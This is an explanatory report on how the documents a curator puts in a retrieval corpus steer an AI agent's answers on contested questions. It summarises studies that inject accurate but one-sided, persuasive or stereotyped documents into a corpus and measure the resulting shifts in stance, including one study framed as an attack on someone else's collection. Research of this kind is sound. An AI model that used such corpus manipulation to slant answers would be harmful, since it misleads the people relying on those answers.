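# How one curator's choice of documents shapes the judgements of an AI agent that answers from them

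## What is a retrieval-grounded agent, and where does a curator's choice enter?

A retrieval-grounded agent is an AI system that decides what to look up, reads the documents it finds and bases its judgements on them, often over several rounds of searching. A curator chooses the collection of documents it searches, called the corpus. The curator might be a student with a folder of articles, a legal publisher, a firm, or the company that makes the assistant. The question is how much of an agent's conclusion comes from the corpus, and so from the curator, and how much from what the underlying model learned in training.

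That underlying model is a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its makers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its continuations resemble what people write. The weights then stay fixed. What the model can state from its weights alone, without reading any documents, is its parametric knowledge. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call language models "frozen snapshots of world knowledge". A client's files and yesterday's news are missing from the snapshot. Further training could add them, but Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that this requires access to the weights, which the makers of closed models do not give, and that it can damage what the model already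 did well.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents relevant to each question, and the model writes its answer from them without any change to its weights. People can inspect and correct the document collection, and the corrections carry over to another model. *Training a Knowledge Base* (2026) contrasts this with methods that edit facts inside the weights.

### One question, step by step

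Suppose a city council is considering a charge for driving into the centre. Its staff have compiled a corpus of reports, submissions and press articles, and a councillor asks an assistant whether the city should adopt the charge.

Much of the work happens before the councillor types anything. Software splits long documents into passages. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues suggests 300 to 500 tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word), with some overlap so that a boundary doesn't cut an idea in half. A smaller neural network, the embedding model, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding model used in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) produces 1,024 numbers per document.

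When the question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system ranks the passages by how closely their vectors point in the question's direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, for which Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, give the formula:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products, and the bars mean a vector's length. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, with two numbers per vector, a question at (1, 2) scores 0.99 against a passage at (2, 3) and 0.45 against a passage at (3, 0), so the passage at (2, 3) ranks higher. The formula has no term for whether a passage is true or which side it takes.

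The system passes the k highest-ranked documents, the top-k, to the model, and k is usually small. Yang and colleagues gave the model five documents from a collection of 51,898. Those five, together with the question and any instructions, make up the context, which is the text the model reads before it answers. A well-built system also shows which documents the reply drew on. A reader can check those five, but they reveal very little about the rest of the collection and nothing about documents that were never added to it.

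Engineers vary this pipeline. Many add a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that reorders the first list of candidates, and many combine vectors with keyword search. Some drop vectors altogether. In *Keyword search is all you need* (2026), an agent ran text searches over files from a Linux command line and changed its search terms when a search failed. Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared vector retrieval with grep, an old command that finds literal strings of text, on 116 questions about stored conversations. Grep was generally more accurate, though the scores depended heavily on the software around the model. All these search tools return only what someone has put in the collection, so the curator's position is the same with each of them.

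### Several searches instead of one

An agent is a language model plus a harness, the code that runs the model in a loop and carries out the searches it requests. In plain RAG, the designer fixes the sequence in advance, typically one search and then an answer. Tang and colleagues distinguish this from an agentic system, in which the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for and how often. In the loop used in *Agentic-R* (2026), which is typical, the model writes out what information it still lacks, composes a query, receives a set of passages and repeats these steps until it has enough to answer.

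For the councillor's question, an agent might look up how such charges affect traffic, find a remark about commuters from the outskirts, and then search for what the charge would cost them. The second query can reach documents that the first one missed, and an agent that looks for objections has a good chance of finding those in the corpus. But even if it read every document, it would still be reading the curator's collection in the curator's proportions. More searching makes the answer depend less on which documents happen to be retrieved, but it doesn't change what the corpus contains.

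### Admission, ranking and use

Selection affects an answer when the curator chooses documents for the corpus, when the system ranks them, and when the model uses the retrieved documents.

We start with admission. Suppose the council's corpus holds twelve documents on the charge, nine for it and three against. The system retrieves five without regard to stance, with every set of five equally likely. On average, 5 × 3/12 = 1.25 of the five will be against. There are C(12,5) = 792 ways to choose five documents, and C(9,5) = 126 of them use only documents in favour. The chance that the model reads no opposing document is therefore 126/792, about 16%.

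| Opposing documents among the five | Ways to draw them | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 15.9% |
| 1 | 378 | 47.7% |
| 2 | 252 | 31.8% |
| 3 | 36 | 4.5% |

Supporting documents are in the majority in about 95% of draws, even though nobody has written anything false or tampered with the search. Had the staff admitted six more opposing documents, making nine on each side, a draw would contain 2.5 opposing documents on average, and the chance of drawing none would fall to 126/8,568, about 1.5%. The staff may have had good grounds for admitting nine supporting documents and only three opposing ones. Perhaps most serious work on such charges favours the charges, but the five documents in the context are not enough to establish that.

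Real rankings are not neutral, although the arithmetic assumes they are. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, treat the corpus, the embedding model and the language model as separate sources of bias. They suggest that, for a question about a famous singer, an embedding model biased towards men could retrieve a document about Michael Jackson, while a corpus biased towards women makes Whitney Houston more likely. They measured one embedding model by the top document it returned for each question. On a scale from −1 (all male or all liberal) to +1, it scored −0.25 on gender and −0.43 on politics. Those figures include any bias in the test collections, so the embedding model's own bias is smaller or larger by an unknown amount.

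The order of results also matters, at least when an agent has to choose what to open. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds with known answers and let ten models search them. One test put a document supporting the right answer and a document supporting a wrong one on the first page of results, and changed only which came first. Putting the wrong one first made models adopt the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points in the nine models where the effect was clear. When the researchers instead gave the models all the evidence in full at the start, they detected an effect of order in only one model. The agents could make only three calls to search or open documents, which probably made them rely on the first page more than agents with more calls would.

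The same trials show that the effect of ranking is hard to separate from how the agent uses the documents. When the wrong document was listed first, Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the correct document, but did so in 43% of the trials where it did not. MiniMax M2.5 opened the correct document in 181 trials and still adopted the wrong answer in 66% of them.

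Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, held retrieval fixed to isolate how a model uses what it reads. For each of 1,907 questions, the model received one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article on the same issue. The researchers then broke the answers into single facts and traced the slanted ones to their source. All five models in the main test reproduced slanted facts from some sides more than from others. Six newer or larger models were no less biased, although the side whose slant they reproduced most changed between generations. The exact sizes of these effects should be treated with some caution, because an automated process labelled the slanted facts and agreed only moderately with human annotators, who did not agree very well with one another either. Even so, a curator cannot ensure balanced answers just by balancing the corpus perfectly.

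### Everyday curators

Much curating is a by-product of other work, such as saving articles for a project. In *LLM Wiki*, Andrej Karpathy (2026) describes a personal knowledge base in which the human picks the sources and asks the questions, while the model writes summaries, links them and keeps them current. One new source may alter ten to fifteen pages. At around a hundred sources, a plain index file that the model reads first can replace vector search. A source then influences answers partly through pages the model wrote about it, and this influence is harder to trace than that of a quoted passage.

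Google's notebook product brings the same arrangement to many more people, with more than 30 million users according to Woodward (2026) in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*. The owner uploads the sources, up to 50 per notebook under the standard limits in Google's *Frequently asked questions*. The owner can also switch off individual sources, and one notebook cannot draw on another, as Google's *Create a notebook in NotebookLM* explains. People with viewing rights to a shared notebook ask questions of a collection that someone else chose. Teachers can attach notebooks to classwork in Google's (2026) classroom software, so a whole class can get answers drawn from one teacher's choice of reading.

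A firm becomes a curator when it connects its files to an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, administrators control which sources are available, and each employee can retrieve only what their existing permissions allow. Two colleagues who ask the same question may therefore get answers drawn from different sets of documents. OpenAI also influences the choice of sources, because it starts new enterprise and education workspaces with a selected set of apps switched on, and administrators who never change the settings keep that selection.

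Other curators serve people they will never meet. The editors of an encyclopaedia decide which subjects get an article, and Wikipedia is the corpus in the most widely used tests of RAG. A legal publisher decides which judgments enter its database, so a lawyer's research assistant that searches there can find only those judgments. The curator can also be an agent, as in *Training a Knowledge Base*, where one builds and reorganises the store, guided by the questions people ask it.

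### Checkable and contested questions

How worrying a curator's influence is depends on the question. "In what year did London introduce its congestion charge?" has a settled answer, 2003. Including the official record in the corpus makes a correct reply more likely, and if the corpus has the date wrong, somebody can show the error. "Should this city introduce one?" is a contested question. Yang and colleagues reserve that kind of label for questions with no universally accepted answer and with evidence for more than one position. Wu and Saxena give the example of stricter carbon regulation, and note that an automated fact-checker has no ground truth to enforce there. Even if every document in the context is accurate and every citation is sound, the answer to such a question can still depend on which documents the curator included. The distinction is not sharp, because contested questions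 have checkable parts, such as how far traffic fell in cities that tried a charge, and good curation improves the answer on those parts.

Since a single answer for or against proves little, researchers look at many. The stance score marks each answer +1 if it is for the proposal, 0 if neutral and −1 if against, and takes the average over a set of contested questions:

s = (answers for − answers against) / (all answers that can be scored)

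Yang and colleagues leave refusals out of the score. If a system answers ten questions with six for, one neutral, one against and two refusals, it scores 5/8, or 0.63. Counting the refusals as zeros would give 0.5 and make the system look more balanced merely because it declined to answer. A score near zero can mean either that every answer was neutral or that half were firmly for and half firmly against.

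Researchers can use the score to measure how an agent's judgements change when the documents vary and the model stays fixed. When Yang and colleagues added accurate but one-sided documents, the score moved towards the side they had added. The score also allows a comparison with the same model answering from its weights alone. If an agent scores +0.1 without documents and +0.4 with the council's corpus, the documents have moved its score by 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is only a rough guide to the weights' contribution, because a model may treat documents that contradict its parametric knowledge (known as knowledge conflict) differently from documents that agree with it.

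## How far do answers move when only the documents change?

Yang and colleagues put 210 questions to Claude Opus 4.8, five on each of 42 contested topics, such as standardised testing, electronic voting machines and selling birth control without a prescription. They then changed only the document collection, adding accurate documents that support one side. The model answered each question in three to five sentences, based on five retrieved documents. GPT-5 mini supplied the labels for the stance score.

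Yang and colleagues describe the added documents as an attack on someone else's collection. But the results apply equally to a curator who honestly prefers one side, because the model receives the same text whoever added it.

### Accurate documents added to one side

The starting collection was almost evenly divided. It held 738 documents for and 740 against, from ProCon, a public source of arguments on controversial issues, as well as a much larger body of general material. Yang and colleagues then added two, four, five or seven documents per topic, either all for or all against. They express the dose as a share:

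r = n / (N + n)

N is the number of ProCon documents the topic started with, and n is the number added. For a topic with 30 documents, adding two makes the new documents 2/32 of the total, or 6.3%, and adding seven makes them 7/37, or 18.9%. The averages over the 42 topics were 6.4% and 18.9%.

This share excludes the general material. The added documents, seven on each of 42 topics, total only 294, well under 1% of everything the system searched. The share also differs from the balance between the two sides. If a topic's 30 original documents were evenly split, adding seven in favour would make the split 22 to 15, or about 59% in favour. That is a much milder imbalance than the nine to three in the council's corpus.

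| Documents added per topic | Average share | Score when all added documents are for | Score when all are against | Gap between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 | 0.427 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 | 0.531 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 |

The score moved further towards the position of the added documents with every increase in the dose. At the highest dose, 209 answers had a usable label in each direction. A score of +0.373 means 78 more of them were for than against, and −0.325 means 68 more were against than for.

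Yang and colleagues measure these shifts from zero, but the model's score with the unaltered collection was +0.043, or nine more answers for than against out of 210. They report that score in a separate test of answer quality. Measured from +0.043, seven supporting documents per topic raised the score by 0.330 and seven opposing ones lowered it by 0.368, so the opposing documents had a slightly larger effect. Two supporting documents per topic raised it by only 0.072. The 95% confidence interval for the resulting score runs from +0.014 to +0.215, which includes the starting point, so the effect of two supporting documents is uncertain. The starting point is also approximate, because Yang and colleagues reused older answers and had no record of the exact model version that produced them. The last column of the table doesn't depend on it, since that column compares two altered collections with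 each other.

The added documents reached the model more often than their share would suggest. At the highest dose they made up 18.9% of the documents, which would put an average of 0.95 of them among the five in the context. The actual average was 1.74 when the additions were in favour and 1.42 when they were against. On average, more than three of the five still came from the original collection.

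The effect of the added documents also depends on the documents around them. Yang and colleagues tried other ways of choosing the five documents. A method that favoured dissimilar documents selected 0.90 added opposing documents per question, and the score was −0.148. A method that took a fixed number from each side selected slightly more, 0.99, but the score was +0.038. Answers from four models made by other companies also moved towards the added documents, by different amounts.

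### Slant on a continuous scale

A label of for, neutral or against is coarse, because a mildly favourable answer and a fervent one both count as +1. Wu and Saxena instead compute a position on a continuous scale, using the same kind of vector that retrieval uses. For each question, they take the vectors of a small set of articles on the same topic with different stances. Since the topic is the same throughout, most of the difference between the vectors should come from the stance. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction along which the vectors differ most. The polarization score of any passage d is its position along that direction:

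PS(d) = u · E(d)

E(d) is the passage's vector, and u is the direction, written as a vector of length 1. For example, suppose four articles have the vectors (3, 1), (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (−3, 1). They differ only in the first number, so u is (1, 0) and their scores are 3, 2, −2 and −3. Either end of the scale could be the positive one.

To test the measure, Wu and Saxena had GPT-5.2 rate 350 passages on 50 questions, using a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The polarization scores put the passages in nearly the same order as GPT-5.2's ratings, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is an identical order. Both measures are automated. Earlier researchers had checked such model ratings against human annotators, but Wu and Saxena did not check their own score against human judgements.

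They then added one-sided passages to a collection of Wikipedia pages and scored both the retrieved passages and the answers for 452 questions. The questions whose retrieved passages shifted most were generally the ones whose answers shifted most. The rank correlation between the two shifts was high for three models of very different sizes: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1.

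An earlier version of Wu and Saxena's paper gives the size of the shifts for the DeepSeek model. One added passage filled about one of the five places in the context, and five filled more than nine-tenths of them. Doubling the number to ten therefore changed the context little, and the answers barely moved further. With ten added, the retrieved passages had shifted by about 0.11 in one direction and 0.16 in the other, and the answers by about 0.08 and 0.12. So the answers moved roughly three-quarters as far as the passages, even though nearly everything in the context came from one side. These numbers have no natural unit, and Wu and Saxena leave open how large a shift must be to change what a reader thinks.

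They also expect the effect to depend on the topic. Where experts broadly agree, it is hard to write accurate passages that depart from the consensus, so a one-sided collection has less material to draw on. One of their examples is the safety of the HPV vaccine for adolescents. The answer reports an established safety record before manipulation, and afterwards adds that some experts have raised concerns about side effects. A shift on a question like this makes the answer less accurate, whereas on carbon regulation, a contested question, it changes which considerations the answer puts first.

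### Articles on COVID-19 treatments

Early treatments for COVID-19 are another case where the evidence came to favour one side. Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, collected 1,117 academic articles published between 2020 and 2022. Most were in line with health authorities, and a minority promoted treatments that regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin. (In a later paper the same group lists 991 and 116 articles, which adds up to 1,107.)

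The researchers grouped the articles by patterns of word use rather than simply into for and against. They looked for pairs of words that often occur close together and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to group the pairs that appear in the same articles. An expert then read the articles at each end of each grouping and described their shared viewpoint. The three groupings gave six viewpoints. One endorses hydroxychloroquine, but the articles at the opposite end cover the pandemic's psychological effects, so the two ends are different ways of writing about the pandemic and not two sides of a dispute. For each question, the system retrieved passages only from the five articles that best represented the matching viewpoint.

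GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, all small or old by the standards of 2026, answered with and without these passages. Salari and colleagues measured how similar the answers were to the articles, using embeddings and word frequencies. Averaged over the models and viewpoints, the embedding similarity rose from 0.77 without documents to 0.82 with them. For the articles endorsing hydroxychloroquine it rose from 0.80 to 0.87, and for those on research ethics it stayed at 0.78. The paper's text and its table of test results are inconsistent about which of the overall differences are statistically significant.

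Similarity to an article is weak evidence that an answer agrees with it, because an answer that rejects a drug shares much of its vocabulary with an article that promotes it. Gemini's answers without documents already had a similarity of 0.81 to the articles endorsing hydroxychloroquine. Yet in the example Salari and colleagues print, Gemini rejects the drug and cites clinical trials and the World Health Organization. The experiment shows that answers come to resemble the supplied articles, but not how often a model changed its position.

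A second version of the prompt described the viewpoint and its typical vocabulary, and asked the model to reflect them. Under this prompt, Gemini wrote that the combination "can be an effective treatment option" even without any documents. The instruction alone had changed the answer, so only the plain prompt isolates the effect of the documents. When the models had the documents, adding the description raised the average embedding similarity only slightly, to 0.84.

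*How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026) studies sampling temperature using the same corpus and models. At a low temperature, a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and at a high temperature it picks less likely words more often. At each of five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, answers with documents were closer to the articles than answers without them.

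With documents, similarity was generally lowest at a temperature of 0.1. It was highest at 0.5 when the prompt described the viewpoint and at 0.9 when it did not, so the abstract's claim that moderate temperatures produce the closest match holds for only one of the prompts. The differences were small. For Qwen2.5, the model most affected by the documents, similarity stayed between 0.85 and 0.864 throughout. In the group's statistical tests, the prompt had about three times as large an effect as temperature. Lowering the temperature to make answers more predictable would therefore do little to reduce a curator's influence.

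Salari and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini the documents and the description of the viewpoint but told it to remain strictly neutral. Its answers then resembled the articles less, and the change was larger in wording than in overall meaning.

### Stereotyped documents and the choice of search method

*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) used multiple-choice questions, so scoring the answers didn't require a judge to interpret free text. In one question, a man and a woman are both late for a board meeting, and the model has to say who was the secretary. The choices are the man, the woman and "unknown". Only "unknown" is correct, because the question doesn't give enough information to tell, and a model that picks the woman is relying on a stereotype.

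The documents were 66,695 single sentences from nine existing datasets, in pairs. One sentence of a pair expresses a stereotype, such as that women cannot drive, and the other reverses it. Zhang and colleagues could therefore build one collection of stereotypes, one of reversed stereotypes and one with everything, and retrieve ten sentences per question from each. Their score is zero for an unbiased model, positive if its mistakes favour historically advantaged groups and negative if they favour disadvantaged ones. GPT-3.5 scored as follows on questions like the one about the secretary:

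| Kind of bias | No documents | Stereotypes only | All sentences | Reversed stereotypes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Race | 10.00 | 24.95 | 16.60 | 6.49 |
| Religion | 8.92 | 14.83 | 8.00 | 2.83 |
| Age | 41.79 | 32.61 | 29.67 | 17.83 |

For all five models and all four kinds of bias, the score was higher with the stereotyped collection than with the reversed one, by between 2.7 and 31.6 points. Compared with no documents, the stereotyped collection raised the score in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and bias, but on age the average over the five models fell slightly, from 31.9 to 30.7. Zhang and colleagues' summary that stereotyped documents amplify every kind of bias is therefore too strong. The models already had a marked lean on age, and documents with the same lean may not increase it much.

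Any movement in this experiment is an error, because a general remark about women is no evidence of who took notes at a particular meeting. The documents even affected questions whose text settled the answer, moving GPT-3.5's gender score from −9.33 without documents to +7.14 with the stereotypes. Collections in Japanese and Chinese produced similar amplification, so the effect is not limited to English.

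Zhang and colleagues also compared three search methods, one based on keywords and two on vectors. The search method affected the bias less than the document collection did, though keyword search was somewhat more sensitive to slanted documents. Retrieving more documents did not always increase the bias, because lower-ranked documents were less relevant to the question.

Kim and colleagues studied the lean of embedding models. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this lean usually causes less skew than the slant of the collection does. But Zhang and colleagues did not choose their three search methods for having different leans, so a strongly slanted embedding model could still matter more than their comparison indicates.

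### Differences between the designs

These experiments differ in what the researchers added, how they measured the answers and what they told the model to do with the documents.

| Study | Documents | Measure of the answers | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Short texts that a model wrote from ProCon passages | Labels from GPT-5 mini | Answer only from the documents, without refusing |
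| Wu and Saxena | Persuasive articles that a model wrote | Position on a stance scale | Think critically and form a conclusion |
| Salari and colleagues, both studies | Published academic articles | Similarity to the articles | Answer only from the documents (plain prompt) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Single sentences from bias datasets | Multiple-choice answers | Pick one of three options |

A judge model can have a slant too. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's labels matched reference labels on 45 of 50 answers. One of the researchers had produced the reference labels by reviewing another model's suggestions, and all 50 answers came from the unaltered collection, so the check does not cover answers written from one-sided documents. If the judge tended to read cautious answers as favourable, the scores for both altered collections would rise, but the gap between them would stay much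 the same. This is another reason to rely on the gap more than on either score alone.

Yang and colleagues have the best evidence that their added documents were accurate. Two human annotators examined 252 of the 588 documents and, after resolving their disagreements, judged that the sources supported every checkable claim. Wu and Saxena used an automated fact-checker, which confirmed a larger proportion of the checkable claims in the added passages than in the original ones. It also rejected some claims in the original pages, so its results are approximate. In the COVID-19 corpus, the two groups of articles differ partly in accuracy, and some of the controversial ones came from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers.

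The texts that Yang and colleagues added were also unusually uniform in length, at 45 to 82 words each, while the human-written documents ran to as many as 361. A real curator picks documents that vary in length, quality and persuasiveness. Experiments with model-written passages cannot show whether one long report would sway an answer more or less than several short summaries.

The instructions probably matter more than any of these differences. Yang and colleagues told the model to use only the retrieved documents, so it could not correct a one-sided set with knowledge from its training. They also told it not to refuse or call the documents insufficient. These restrictions probably made the measured effect larger than it would be for an assistant without them. Wu and Saxena gave their models more freedom, asking them to weigh the arguments and reach their own conclusion instead of summarising,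 and the answers still followed the passages. But the two experiments used different models, questions and doses, so comparing their results cannot show how much the restrictions add.

In the COVID-19 work, the instruction changed along with the documents. Salari and colleagues' published prompts tell the model to use its prior knowledge when it has no documents and to ignore that knowledge when it does. Some of the rise in similarity may therefore come from the instruction. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the documents fixed and change only the sentence that restricts the model to them. Yang and colleagues' results are most informative about assistants with that restriction, such as one a firm has told to answer only from its own files.

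## How much is due to the documents and how much to the model?

The experiments above mostly varied the documents and kept the model fixed. They show that a curator can change an agent's answers, but not whether the choice of documents matters more than the choice of model. To find that out, researchers have to vary both.

The council could run such a test with two corpora on the driving charge, one from its staff and one from a residents' association. Several assistants, each with a different underlying model, would answer the same contested questions from each corpus under the same instructions. Each combination of corpus and model would get a stance score. If the scores differ widely between the corpora and hardly at all between the models, the curator's choice has the larger effect.

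Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, puts numbers on this comparison. It treats the score of model m with corpus c as a sum of four parts:

y(c, m) = μ + α(c) + β(m) + γ(c, m)

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The corpus effect α(c) is the average score of all the models with corpus c, minus μ. The model effect β(m) is the average score of model m over all the corpora, minus μ. The interaction γ(c, m) is the rest of the score, and it differs from zero when a corpus changes one model's score more than the others'.

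When each of M models answers from each of C corpora, the squared differences from the average split exactly into three terms:

Σ(y − μ)² = M Σα² + C Σβ² + Σγ²

Dividing each term on the right by the total gives the shares due to the corpus, the model and the interaction. If two models both score +0.4 with one corpus and −0.4 with the other, the corpus's share is 100%. If one model scores +0.2 with both corpora and the other scores −0.2 with both, the model's share is 100%. If one model scores +0.4 with one corpus and −0.4 with the other, while the second model scores 0 with both, the corpus and the interaction each have a 50% share, because the effect of the corpus depends entirely on which model reads it.

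### Four models and two opposite corpora

Yang and colleagues ran a test of this kind at their highest dose, the average share of 18.9%. They replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with four models from other companies and kept the questions, retrieved documents, instructions and judge the same.

| Model | Score with supporting documents added | Score with opposing documents added | Average of the two | Gap between the two |
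|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | −0.027 | 0.794 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | +0.112 | 0.413 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | +0.041 | 0.788 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | +0.091 | 0.809 |

Yang and colleagues do not split the variance of these scores, so the calculation below is this report's own. Anyone can repeat it from the table.

The average of the eight scores is 0.054. The four scores with supporting documents average 0.4045 and the four with opposing documents average −0.2965, so the corpus effects are +0.3505 and −0.3505. The model effects are −0.081 for DeepSeek, +0.0575 for Gemma, −0.013 for Kimi and +0.0365 for Llama. For DeepSeek with the opposing documents, the average plus the two effects is 0.054 − 0.3505 − 0.081 = −0.3775. The actual score is −0.424, so the interaction is −0.0465.

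| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 4 × (0.3505² + 0.3505²) = 0.983 | 92.6% |
| Model | 2 × (0.081² + 0.0575² + 0.013² + 0.0365²) = 0.023 | 2.1% |
| Interaction | Sum of the eight squared remainders = 0.055 | 5.2% |

About 93% of the variation between the scores is associated with the corpus, 2% with the model and 5% with the interaction between the two. Adding Claude Opus 4.8's two scores from the main experiment, +0.373 and −0.325, changes the shares to 94%, 2% and 4%.

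Gemma alone accounts for three-quarters of the interaction in the four-model version. It followed the supporting documents much as the other models did but moved only slightly towards the opposing ones. It gave fewer usable answers than the others because it refused some questions and a content filter blocked some of its replies, but the missing answers do not explain the difference. With the opposing documents, only 9 of its 210 answers are missing, and counting all nine as "against" would lower its score only to about −0.13.

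The ratio of 93 to 2 comes from squared differences, which make a large influence look even larger beside a small one. On the stance scale itself, the two corpora differ by 0.701 on average, about five times the 0.139 between the lowest and highest model averages (−0.027 and +0.112). The confidence intervals extend roughly 0.1 either side of each score, so part of the 2% and the 5% may be chance.

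### Why 93% is too high for most cases

Yang and colleagues built the two corpora to be opposites. The size of the corpus share depends on how far apart the corpora are, and two ordinary curators would rarely differ so consistently across all 42 topics. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 give a rough idea of the effect of a smaller difference, since its two scores were 0.698 apart at the highest dose and 0.244 apart at the lowest. If the other four models' gaps shrank in the same proportion and their average scores stayed the same, the corpus share would be about 80% and the model share about 15%. However, on average, fewer than two of the five documents in each context came from the added material, so a folder that contained only one side could move the answers further than these corpora did.

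The choice of models matters in the same way. A lean that all four models share does not appear in the model effect, because it is part of the average, μ. That average was slightly positive, which could reflect a common lean from training, but could equally come from a judge that rates cautious answers as favourable or from supporting documents that happened to be more persuasive. If most of the leading models were trained on similar text, comparing them will understate how much training matters.

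The 93% also describes averages over about 200 answers, not single answers. Each answer counts as +1, 0 or −1, and answers vary widely between questions. If no answers were neutral, the variance of single answers would be 1 − 0.054², or about 0.997. The corpus effect contributes 0.3505², or 0.123, which is about 12% of that variance. If half the answers were neutral, its share would be about 25%. The rest comes from the question, each model's inclination on that topic, and chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. A full test would treat the question as a third factor and collect several answers for each combination of corpus, model and question.

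The corpus is one of several influences on the answer a councillor gets to a single question. The averages are a better guide for an organisation whose assistant answers thousands of questions, because the differences between questions largely cancel out, leaving the effect of the corpus.

The instruction to answer only from the retrieved documents probably inflates the documents' share more than anything else does. To see how much the model's weights matter without that instruction, we need the research on knowledge conflict, where documents contradict what a model learned in training.

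### Early results that seemed to disagree

This research began with models much smaller than today's assistants. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaced that answer everywhere in the accompanying passage. In their example, a passage about the First World War now stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. A model that still answered "Germany" was relying on its training instead of the passage.

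They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and summarised the results with a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = p(old) / (p(old) + p(new))

Here p(old) is the proportion of answers that kept the original name, and p(new) is the proportion that gave the name in the altered passage. The formula ignores the many answers that gave neither.

The models kept the old answer up to 20% of the time after training on a common set of questions, and up to 75% after training on questions about news articles. This share rose with model size, from 60 million parameters to 11 billion. Longpre and colleagues reduced it to a negligible level by also training models on altered passages. So developers partly determine how much weight a model gives to its documents, whether or not they mean to.

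A year later, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found nearly the opposite. They gave a model up to 100 passages instead of one and replaced the answer in all of them. The memorisation ratio was 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another. A model in the earlier work had kept the old answer 17% of the time and taken the new one 47% of the time, a ratio of 17/(17+47), or 27%.

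Chen and colleagues trace the difference to how well retrieval worked during training. With one passage per question, the passage contained the right answer only about half the time, so the model learned to fall back on its memory. With 100 passages, the right answer was there nearly 90% of the time, and the model learned to copy it. When only some of the passages were altered, so that they conflicted, the models tended to choose the answer that matched their training. Their confidence hardly dropped, so a user would have had no warning of the conflict. If a curator keeps an old report and its replacement in the same corpus, the model may therefore give the figure it learned in training even though the newer one is there.

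Models looked even more receptive in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), which replaced swapped names with fluent passages that argued for the wrong answer. Models shown one such passage adopted its answer about 96% of the time, according to the summary in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). When supporting and contradicting passages appeared together, models again favoured those that agreed with their training.

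Jeripity Venkata argues that these studies don't really contradict one another, because they put models in different situations. Swapping a name leaves a passage slightly incoherent, which is a cue that it may be unreliable, and a fluent passage lacks that cue. This is plausible, but the contrast with Longpre and colleagues is smaller than Jeripity Venkata suggests. Jeripity Venkata states that Longpre and colleagues' models ignored the passage about 47% of the time, but in the figures that Chen and colleagues reproduce, 47% is the proportion of answers that followed the altered passage. Only 17% kept the old answer, and most of the remaining answers were wrong.

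### What the instruction asks for

In recent work, the largest differences come from the instructions researchers give the model. Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a particular film. A sentence stating a wrong answer preceded each question. In one version, the model received no other information. In another, the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, before it received the contradicting sentence. For 100 of the questions, the prompt also told the model which source to use.

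| Model | Follows the sentence when it appears alone | Follows it after giving its own answer | Follows it when told to use only the document | Follows it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

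The same arithmetic applies to the last two columns, which compare two instructions instead of two corpora. The instruction accounts for about 78% of the variation, the model for 11% and the interaction for 11%. These figures are also new calculations from the published rates. The interaction is larger than it was for the corpora because Llama and DeepSeek often kept following the sentence when told not to.

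The "only the document" column corresponds to the rule in Yang and colleagues' prompt, so their 93% describes the condition in which a model's training counts for least. The organisation that picks an assistant's documents often writes its instructions too. If it tells the assistant to use nothing else, its choice of documents has much more influence on the answers.

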